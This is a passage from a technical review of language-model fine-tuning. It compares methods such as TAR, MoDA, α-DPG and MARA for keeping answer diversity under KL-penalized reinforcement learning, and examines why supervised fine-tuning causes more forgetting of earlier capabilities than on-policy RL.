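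On MATH, conditional KL with a strength of 1 preserved the diversity of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. It also had higher pass@k than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. The evidence is preliminary, since Huang, Yan and colleagues used one small model and list a single random seed. The method also needs at least two correct answers in a group, so it gives the least protection on hard problems, where rare solutions are most at risk. In the shorter runs, they sampled four answers per problem, so the penalty would be active in only 18% of groups for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time.

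TAR can help even when a correct answer no longer appears among the samples. Before training, Li, Galhotra and Cardie sampled 128 answers to each problem from the base model and stored up to three correct ones with very different embeddings. During training, they compared each stored answer's average log-probability per token with its value under the base model. An answer whose average had fallen by b nats got a supervised training weight of 1 − exp(−b), or about 0.1 for a drop of 0.1 nats, and an answer whose average hadn't fallen got a weight of 0. Tokens whose probability had dropped most got the largest share of the correction.

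| Model (parameters) | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Unique equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None | 20.9% | 44.2% | 51% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 44% |
| 0.5 billion | TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 40% |
| 1.5 billion | TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 43% |

TAR recovered about 40% to 60% of the equation diversity that GRPO had lost. The accuracy gains are less certain because pass@1 and pass@8 are averages over six tests, and AMC 2023 counts as much as the others despite having only 40 problems. At both model sizes, most of the improvement in pass@8 over GRPO comes from solving two or three more AMC problems. Half of the larger model's gain in pass@1 comes from solving four more.

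Adaptive replay (TAR) preserved far more of the base model's correct solutions than GRPO did. Li, Galhotra and Cardie counted a correct solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. With TAR, the model forgot 0–4% of solutions, even on test problems it had never trained on. Long solutions can cross this threshold easily, because a tenfold drop over 300 tokens takes an average decrease of less than 1% per token. The model may therefore still often write close variants of a solution counted as forgotten.

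Supervised training on all the stored answers, without TAR's weights, preserved about as much diversity but reached only 37.6% pass@1 on the larger model. Applying the correction to every stored answer, however small the drop, kept the model close to its starting point and similarly reduced accuracy. As in the DQO comparison, Li, Galhotra and Cardie mostly ran the competing methods at their developers' recommended settings, which may not suit models this small.

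### A method for open-ended writing

Poems and research ideas have no verifier, so training needs another check on quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, which rewards variety directly and keeps a KL penalty. This differs from distribution matching because nobody specifies how often each kind of answer should appear. During training, the model answers each request six times, each time after an instruction such as "You are role 3". The roles have numbers but no descriptions, and the model learns to make them differ.

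A separate reward model scores the quality of each answer. An answer can earn a diversity reward only if its score passes a threshold based on five answers from the untrained model to the same request. The diversity reward is the answer's distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five answers in its group, so one unusual answer can't earn it for the whole group. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, two easy ways to make answers look different.

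On held-out open-ended requests, MoDA raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.13 to 0.48, while the strongest competing method, DivPO, reached 0.27. Some of MoDA's gain comes from the role instructions, but the trained model was still 77% more diverse than the untrained one with the same instructions. MoDA also produced 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers. Without a role instruction, the model gives a single answer in the usual way.

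Greater diversity didn't always come with better quality. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied responses, the version of MoDA that answers without a hidden chain of reasoning improved in both diversity and quality. With reasoning turned on, the distance between answers rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When the task was to propose future research papers from earlier ones, MoDA without reasoning barely increased diversity and slightly lowered quality.

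Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without reasoning, but only from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. Some of the larger gain may reflect better answer formatting. A 9-billion-parameter GLM model rose from 22% to 85% on GSM8K after the same kind of training, although the training set did not focus specifically on mathematics. The diversity results are more convincing because they also hold on average for the Llama and GLM models and across three random seeds.

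## Whether the target or the divergence causes the remaining loss of diversity

Training with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to a target distribution, yet models trained this way still tend to lose diversity. The target itself may be concentrated on a few answers, or it may be diverse but minimizing the reverse KL produces a model that covers only part of it. Researchers disagree about which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the answer. A developer should change the reward or β in the first case, and keep the target but approximate it differently in the second.

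### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

A mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem. Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking, because minimizing it can give a model that covers one mode well and misses others. They call the forward KL mass-covering, because minimizing it gives a model that covers every mode, even if the model then also produces texts that are very unlikely under the target.

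Suppose a target distribution over two-word texts gives "red red" and "blue blue" a probability of 49% each, and "red blue" and "blue red" 1% each. Suppose also that a model chooses the two words independently. The forward KL is lowest when the model chooses each color half of the time, which covers both modes but makes half of its texts mixed. The reverse KL is lowest when the model chooses one color about 97.6% of the time. If that color is red, 95% of its texts are "red red", under 5% are mixed, and fewer than one in 1,000 are "blue blue".

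This difference disappears if the model can choose the second word based on the first, as any real language model does. It can then match the target exactly, and both divergences are 0. The choice of divergence therefore matters only if the model can't match the target or if training stops before it does.

### The argument that the divergence is at fault

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of diversity to the divergence. They start from the filtered base model, which gives only correct answers and keeps their relative probabilities. With a verifier, the target of penalized training approaches this distribution as β goes to 0, so they consider the target sound. But they assume that the network can't match it exactly, so the choice of divergence determines what the model gives up. The gradient of the reverse KL contains the gradient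 of the accuracy multiplied by 1/β. At β = 0.001 that factor is 1,000, so the accuracy term far outweighs the term that preserves diversity.

Marc Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* works out the mechanism using a base model with five possible outputs, three of them correct.

| | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Correct 3 | Wrong (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
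| Filtered model | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% |
| Balanced candidate | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 7% |
| Lopsided candidate | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% |

The balanced candidate is much closer to the filtered model, but the lopsided one is more accurate. The penalized objective is the accuracy minus β times the KL from the base model. This KL is 0.44 nats for the balanced candidate and 1.22 for the lopsided one. The lopsided candidate's accuracy is 0.05 higher and its KL is 0.78 nats higher, so the objective favors it when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both at such a β, so the problem arises only if the network can't produce the filtered model.

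The argument also holds only if the most accurate models attainable with the network are less diverse. That is plausible, since perfecting one kind of proof may be easier for a network than perfecting several, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

Li, Li and colleagues, who developed DMPO, also blame the reverse KL, and they expect FlowRL to remain prone to collapse because it minimizes the same divergence. DPG minimizes the forward KL using weighted samples from a model, so Li, Li and colleagues are too pessimistic when they dismiss that divergence as impractical because it requires samples from the target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the base model on a fixed pool of its own correct answers, also minimizes the forward KL to the filtered model, though it can overfit that pool.

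### The argument that the target is at fault

GX-Chen and colleagues assume instead that a large language model is flexible enough to match its target. Fully minimizing either the forward or the reverse KL divergence would then produce the target itself, so a collapsed model implies a collapsed target. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have a high probability, and they show that common settings specify targets that are not multimodal in this sense.

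Both failures follow from the log-ratio formula. With a small β, slight differences in reward concentrate the target on the highest-reward answers. When rewards are equal, a good answer that was rare in the base model stays rare. In both cases, even perfect optimization with unlimited compute would not make the model more diverse.

Switching the penalty to the forward KL from the base model doesn't solve the first problem. Huang and colleagues prove in their work on strategy collapse that, under this penalty, all strategies below the top one have a combined probability of at most β/Δ, where Δ is the reward gap between the top strategy and the next best. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.001, the top strategy gets at least 99.5%.

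Both sides discuss forward and reverse KL, but they apply them in different places. GX-Chen and colleagues vary the divergence in the penalty, which changes the target distribution. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues keep the target fixed and vary the divergence that training minimizes. A result about the penalty's divergence therefore doesn't refute a claim about the training divergence, or vice versa.

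### Two meanings of diversity

The two groups also disagree about what a diverse model is. In the four-response example, if the verifier accepts B, C and D, the filtered target gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues would say this target preserves all of the base model's diversity, because the correct answers keep their ratios. The target isn't multimodal by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, because D is as good as B but 30 times less likely.

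An even split satisfies the second definition but violates the first. Its KL from the filtered model is 0.72 nats, all of which is unnecessary drift from the base model. But it makes rare answers much easier to find. Ten samples from the even split include D 98% of the time, compared with 22% for the filtered model.

Neither definition suits every purpose. Someone searching for an unusual proof may prefer the even split over methods. But an even split over exact texts makes little sense, because each clumsy correct solution would be as likely as each clear one, and there are far more ways to write a clumsy one. The base model's proportions contain information about what people write.

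Clear definitions resolve part of the disagreement. With a verifier, the penalized target has a pass@k at least as high as the base model's at every k, because it makes every correct answer more likely. So the target can't explain why trained reasoning models have lower pass@k than their base models at large k, and the cause must be either how training approximates the target or the lack of a penalty. With a reward model that gives good answers slightly different scores, the target can easily be narrower than the base model, and GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation is much stronger.

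### One target, four divergences

The cleanest way to test the divergence is to keep the target fixed and change nothing else. Go and colleagues made this possible in 2023 with f-DPG, which extends DPG to a large family of divergences. An f-divergence uses a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the target:

D_f(πθ‖p) = Σ p(x) · f(πθ(x)/p(x))

An extra term covers texts that the target rules out. The same steps that gave the policy gradient turn the gradient of the divergence into an average over the model's own samples:

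E[f′(πθ(x)/p(x)) · ∇θ log πθ(x)]

Training moves against the gradient of the divergence, so −f′(πθ(x)/p(x)) takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. Go and colleagues call it a pseudo-reward because it changes as the model does. In the table, u stands for p(x)/πθ(x), and each pseudo-reward is shifted so that it equals 0 when πθ(x) = p(x).

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Text 100 times too rare | Text 100 times too common |
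|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | 99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | log u | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + u)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The forward KL gives a large reward to texts that are much less likely under the model than under the target, but a single such text can dominate a batch. The reward under the reverse KL has no lower limit, so texts with almost no probability under the target are strongly penalized. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both extremes by comparing each distribution to the average of the two.

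Go and colleagues compared all four on GPT-2. In their sentiment experiment, the target was the base model's distribution multiplied by the tenth power of a classifier's probability that the text is positive. Penalized training has the same target when the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β = 0.1.

The model trained to minimize the reverse KL produced the most positive texts but the least diverse ones. Its Self-BLEU-5 score was 0.70, against 0.62 to 0.65 for the other three (higher means less diverse). Its texts were also slightly more fluent, with a perplexity of 53 instead of 59 or 60. All four models had the same target, so the target can't explain these differences.

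The choice of divergence made almost no difference to diversity when the requirement was to include a particular word, with Self-BLEU-5 between 0.66 and 0.67 for all four divergences. The word appeared in 66% of texts with Jensen–Shannon, 60% with the reverse KL or total variation, and 45% with the forward KL.

The forward KL did poorly in these word tasks even when Go and colleagues measured the result by the forward KL itself, and even though they had chosen the training settings for it. They suspect its noisy pseudo-rewards are the cause, in which case a divergence can also affect the result by making training harder. Across the tasks, the reverse KL generally gave high compliance with low diversity, and the forward KL gave low compliance with high diversity. Jensen–Shannon consistently offered a good compromise. In the sentiment task, the order of the methods stayed about the same from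 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Moving gradually between the two KLs

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues applied the idea to verifier rewards with α-DPG. It uses the α-divergences, a subfamily of f-divergences with

f(t) = [t^α − αt − (1 − α)] / [α(α − 1)]

As α approaches 0, the divergence becomes the forward KL, and as α approaches 1, it becomes the reverse KL. The pseudo-reward is

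(u^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

In practice, they drop the division by 1 − α and cap the result at 10. Here are the values for the partly collapsed four-response model, with the filtered model as the target.

| Response | Target | Model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0% | 8% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 75% | 83% | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.0001 |
| C | 22.5% | 8% | 1.81 | 1.17 | 0.001 |
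| D | 2.5% | 1% | 1.50 | 0.99 | 0.0009 |

At low α, the update favors C and D over B because the model produces C and D too rarely. At α = 0.999, the three correct answers get almost identical values, so the update is almost the same as REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward. Raising α therefore moves the method from distribution matching toward plain reward maximization.

Let s be the model's accuracy and g its distribution over correct answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into two parts:

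D_α(πθ, p) = (1 − s^α) / [α(1 − α)] + s^α · D_α(g, p)

The first part penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite.

In their example, the target has two equally likely correct answers. One model gives each of them 33% of the time and is wrong 34% of the time. Another gives one of them 80% of the time and the other 10%, and is wrong 10% of the time. Near α = 0 the first model has the lower divergence (0.42 against 0.57), but at α = 0.5 the second does (0.58 against 0.75). The parameter α thus sets how much imbalance among correct answers is acceptable in exchange for higher accuracy.

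### The theorem-proving experiment

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues tested α-DPG on Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. Most runs, including the α-DPG runs, used 200 updates, each with four proofs for each of 128 problems. Estimating each problem's normalizing constant from four proofs worked about as well as computing it in advance from 128 proofs.

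The last column of the table is the entropy of the lemmas that the proofs use, in nats.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 2.59 |
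| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty greatly improved pass@1, but the untrained model overtook it by pass@16. On one test problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. α-DPG with α = 0.25 had the best coverage of any method, leaving only three previously solvable problems unsolved after 256 attempts. At α = 0.995 and above, α-DPG matched the precision of the best reinforcement learning method tested, which scored 71.8%.

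There is a clear trade-off between precision and coverage, but its finer details are uncertain. One percentage point of pass@256 is two problems, so α = 0.25 solved only four more than the untrained model. Pass@256 also varied a lot between neighboring settings, from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at α = 0.97 and 83.5% at α = 0.98. A variant of GRPO that gives extra reward for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability reached 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α = 0.9.

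These results don't show that the reverse KL caused GRPO's loss of coverage. Without a penalty, GRPO has no single target, so it doesn't minimize a reverse KL. The run with β = 0.1 is a better comparison, and it lost no coverage. It solved two fewer problems than α = 0 and three fewer than α = 0.25, with similar precision. A strong penalty preserved coverage almost as well as changing the divergence did. Even this run doesn't isolate the effect of the reverse KL, because GRPO's usual penalty estimator follows the gradient of the forward KL from the base model.

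None of the models came close to its target. With β = 0.1, under either form of the penalty, the optimum would be correct at least 90% of the time even on a problem that the base model solves in 1% of attempts, but the trained model's pass@1 was 61%. The filtered target would always be correct, but the model trained with α = 0.25 reached only 62%. These scores are for new problems, so imperfect generalization explains some of the gap, but 200 updates may also have been too few. The experiment therefore can't show which model each divergence would eventually produce.

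The evidence also comes from one base model and one task. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues acknowledge this and add that training is unstable at α of about 0.5 or lower without the cap on the pseudo-reward. At α = 0.25, the cap applies to any proof that the model produces less than about 1/24 as often as the target distribution would. A proof that is 100 times too rare then gets the same pseudo-reward as one that is 1,000 times too rare, so the capped method no longer exactly minimizes the α-divergence.

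### Changing the target instead

GX-Chen and colleagues developed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to give all good answers the same probability in the target. The developer chooses a reward threshold for what counts as good. In each batch, the good answer with the highest probability under the base model becomes the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every good answer x gets

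r(z) + β · [log π0(z) − log π0(x)]

An answer that is rare in the base model thus gets a bonus that exactly cancels its rarity. In the four-response example with a verifier and β = 0.1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C gets 1.12 and D gets 1.34. All three then have a target probability of about 33%, and A's is close to zero. The method needs no separate measure of diversity, but it ignores quality differences above the threshold.

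In their simplest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with ordinary KL penalties of various strengths and several random seeds. All but one of these runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still used the right format.

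The collapse in the ordinary runs is weaker evidence than it seems that the target causes the loss of diversity. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the penalized target keeps the base model's ratio between them. That target would be nearly all 1s only if the base model already wrote 1 almost every time, and it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because a model of this size can easily represent a choice between two numbers. At least some of the collapse must therefore arise during training, perhaps from the random drift between equally rewarded answers that also occurs in small simulations.

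But MARA's success suggests that the target matters. With the usual KL penalty, doubling an answer's probability lowers its penalized reward by β log 2, with or without MARA. The pull back toward the target is therefore equally strong in both cases, but MARA's target is an even split between 1 and 2. If the base model strongly favors 1, the probabilities can randomly drift further from an even split than from the usual target before 2 disappears from the samples.

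In a more realistic experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 chat prompts. They then generated ten answers to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. One comparison method was RLOO, a policy gradient method that leaves each sample out of its own baseline. MARA used the same kind of algorithm, with either forward or reverse KL as the penalty.

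| Training | Test reward | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest test reward and the most varied wording. With the forward KL, it also gave more distinct kinds of answer, though standard errors of about 0.25 make the gain over the untrained model uncertain. Every trained model had a lower semantic diversity (the average distance in meaning between answers) than the untrained model's 0.220, and MARA with the reverse KL had the lowest.

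This is unsurprising because MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, and many different texts can have nearly the same meaning. If one idea has 1,000 good phrasings and another has ten, a target that gives every phrasing equal probability gives the first idea 99% of the total. The result shows only that this target doesn't specify variety of meaning, so the choice of target may still matter.

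The same limit appears in a drug-discovery experiment with MARA, where models proposed molecules for a reward based on protein binding and ease of synthesis. Compared with REINVENT, a standard method, MARA raised the number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task, but the count of molecules with clearly different structures fell from 67 to 59. On a second task, at a stricter reward threshold, unique molecules rose from 1,098 to 1,235, while the count of different structures stayed at eight.

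### Where training would end and how it gets there

If the divergence does reduce diversity, it could do so in two ways. The network may be unable to match the target, so the best approximation depends on the divergence. Or the network may be able to match the target, but training temporarily reduces diversity and stops before it recovers. Longer training would help only in the second case.

The most direct evidence comes from Go and colleagues, who repeated their comparison of divergences with a pretrained model as the target and trained a network of the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. With the reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early in training, but the model later recovered and covered the rest of the target. The reverse KL can therefore cause a temporary loss of diversity even when its optimum is diverse. The forward KL still did worse than the other divergences,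 and its pseudo-rewards were again noisy, so its weak results don't come only from limited capacity.

The GPT-2 result supports part of each argument. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a flexible model can reach a diverse target by minimizing the reverse KL. But a developer who stops training while entropy is falling still gets a collapsed model, and most training on verifier rewards stops far from its optimum. Recovery may also be harder in that kind of training, because a model that samples only a few answers per problem rarely rediscovers a method it has almost stopped using. The GPT-2 result doesn't show whether a 7-billion-parameter prover could recover, or whether it could match a filtered target for thousands of problems at once.

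Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues propose a test that they haven't yet run. They would start training with a low α, which encourages coverage, and raise it gradually to favor precision. They would then compare the result with a model trained at the high final α from the start. If the gradual schedule preserves more diversity, the course of training matters. If both models end up with the same coverage, the loss is more likely due to the best approximation the network can reach at the final α.

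In such a test, training would have to continue at the final value of α until coverage stopped changing. If it stopped sooner, the model might still be diverse only because it had too little time to collapse.

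## Which kinds of fine-tuning keep earlier capabilities

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its other skills, so that training on chemistry questions makes it worse at programming. This is catastrophic forgetting in the second sense. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. This seems to count against distribution matching, because SFT minimizes the forward KL to the distribution its examples come from, and DPG, which researchers proposed to prevent forgetting, also minimizes a forward KL.

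### Drift on one task and damage on another

Performance on an old task depends on how the model answers that task's prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

√(KL(π_old‖πθ) / 2)

where π_old is the model before the new training, and the KL covers whole answers to the old task's prompts. A KL of 0.02 nats allows a fall of at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the limit allows any fall.

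Developers usually measure KL on the new task's prompts rather than on prompts from old tasks, because nobody has prompts for everything a model can do. That measurement alone doesn't show how much the model has changed on old tasks. If a model had separate parameters for chemistry and programming, training on chemistry could change every chemistry answer without affecting the programs it writes. Real models share parameters between tasks, so a large change on one task probably causes changes on others, but only experiments can show how reliably.

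### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that KL on the new task predicts forgetting well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They tested it on six benchmarks of other skills: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (factual accuracy), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

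For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, the researchers used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used only correct answers, written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Lighter training causes less forgetting but also less learning, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on other tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

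Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs to find out what predicts forgetting than was practical with language models, so they built a toy version with a three-layer image classifier. They first trained the network to recognize clothing (FashionMNIST) and to label handwritten digits by parity (ParityMNIST). Any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct, so each image has five correct labels, much as a prompt can have several correct answers. They then fine-tuned the network only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

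Across all the methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π0‖πθ) on the digit images. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for the opposite direction, KL(πθ‖π0), and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. The 0.96 applies only to this toy network. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attributed to noisier estimates.

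The most important result for distribution matching is that SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning, and gave the best trade-off in the experiment, when its labels were drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. That distribution is the base model filtered to correct answers, P = π0·b. By contrast, if the base model spreads its answers evenly over the five even labels, a network that always answers 0 has moved log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the base model without becoming any more accurate.

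### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

With a reward of 0 or 1, a policy gradient without a baseline raises the probability of the model's own correct samples. Those samples follow the current model's distribution filtered to correct answers, which is the closest always-correct distribution to the current model, so each update moves toward a nearby solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if the model fits this filtered distribution almost completely in every round, it ends at the representable always-correct model with the smallest KL(πθ‖π0). The proof assumes that the possible models form an exponential family, which the paper acknowledges neural networks generally don't.

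Real training also takes a small gradient step in each round instead of fitting the filtered distribution, which changes the result. If B, C and D earn equal rewards in the example with four responses, training slowly moves all the probability to B instead of keeping the base proportions. REINFORCE also moved the GPT-2 models far from where they started. Training therefore tends to find nearby solutions but does not always do so.

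Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways. It is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current samples, and it can make wrong answers less likely. To test which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from fixed examples of both correct and incorrect answers, forgot about as much as SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from on-policy training.

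### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, the MATH benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT examples, and again only correct ones went into training. The table gives percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

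| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

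SFT learned more on IFEval, but it lost much more of its earlier capabilities on every task. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports little effect from removing the penalty. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similarly low forgetting in distilled DeepSeek R1 models, whose ability to follow instructions hardly changed after further reinforcement learning.

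For the two smaller models, Chen and colleagues also estimated KL(π0‖πθ) on the new task. They included Self-SFT, which trains the model on correct answers it generated before training began. Each cell below gives the drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points, then the KL.

| Model | New task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
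| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and loss over these 18 results is only 0.52, so Chen and colleagues doubt that KL explains forgetting. But much of the weakness comes from pooling the tasks, because KL is far higher on Countdown than on the others. Within a single task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each of these correlations is based on only six results and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the larger KL had the smaller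 loss.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, also from six results per combination. KL on the new task is therefore a reasonable warning sign when comparing runs of one model on one task, but it's a poor way to compare different tasks, and no fixed value is safe.

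### The same divergence with different targets

Chen and colleagues explain their results by the direction of the KL divergence. They view SFT as minimizing the forward KL to an ideal model and reinforcement learning as minimizing the reverse KL. They argue that minimizing the reverse KL causes less forgetting when a model already has several modes, although one would expect more because the reverse KL can drop modes. They illustrate this with bell curves.

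In the simulation, the model started with one curve over its old skill and another at some distance from the new task. Training with reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Training with forward KL also took probability from the old curve and reduced its overlap with the old skill by 0.12. When the model had only one curve, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL (0.64 against 0.70). Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further away.

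The forward-KL model in this simulation saw samples only from the new task, so nothing in its data represented the old skill. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out what this implies. Let β be the share of probability that the model gives to old behavior (here β is not a penalty strength), and suppose old and new outputs don't overlap. The forward KL to the new data is then

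−log(1 − β) + a term that does not depend on β

The forward KL to a target with only new behavior is smallest when the model's share of old behavior, β, is 0, so training removes the old behavior even if the model already represents it perfectly. For the reverse KL, the paper uses a target that contains a share α of old behavior, and the optimum keeps that share. The paper's formulas also show that the forward KL to this same target is smallest at β = α. Forgetting at the optimum therefore depends on whether the target includes the old behavior, not on the direction of the KL.

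The mixture is a simplification because programming and chemistry questions are different prompts, each with its own distribution over answers. Better chemistry answers don't directly take probability from programs, so any loss of programming ability has to come through shared parameters. Still, the difference between targets explains most of the apparent contradiction. SFT on outside data pulls the model toward another writer's distribution, which may be far from its own. A matching target such as π0·b takes its proportions from the base model and changes only what is needed to meet the requirement.

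Learning from an outside teacher can cause forgetting even when the teacher is always right. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified linear model, that learning such a preference on a new task can cause wrong answers on an old one. Reinforcement learning avoids this in that model because every correct wording earns the same reward. But the proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among wordings, and ordinary policy gradients tend to amplify any existing preference.

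*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. After SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model showed forgetting on many more tasks than a Qwen model did, presumably because the teacher wrote more like the Qwen student. However, the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was only pretrained, so Gemma may have forgotten more because it had more capabilities to lose.

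### Why a nearby target is not enough

Self-SFT is the hardest case to explain by the training target alone. It trains on the base model's own samples, filtered to correct answers. The same target worked very well in the parity experiment, but Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU.

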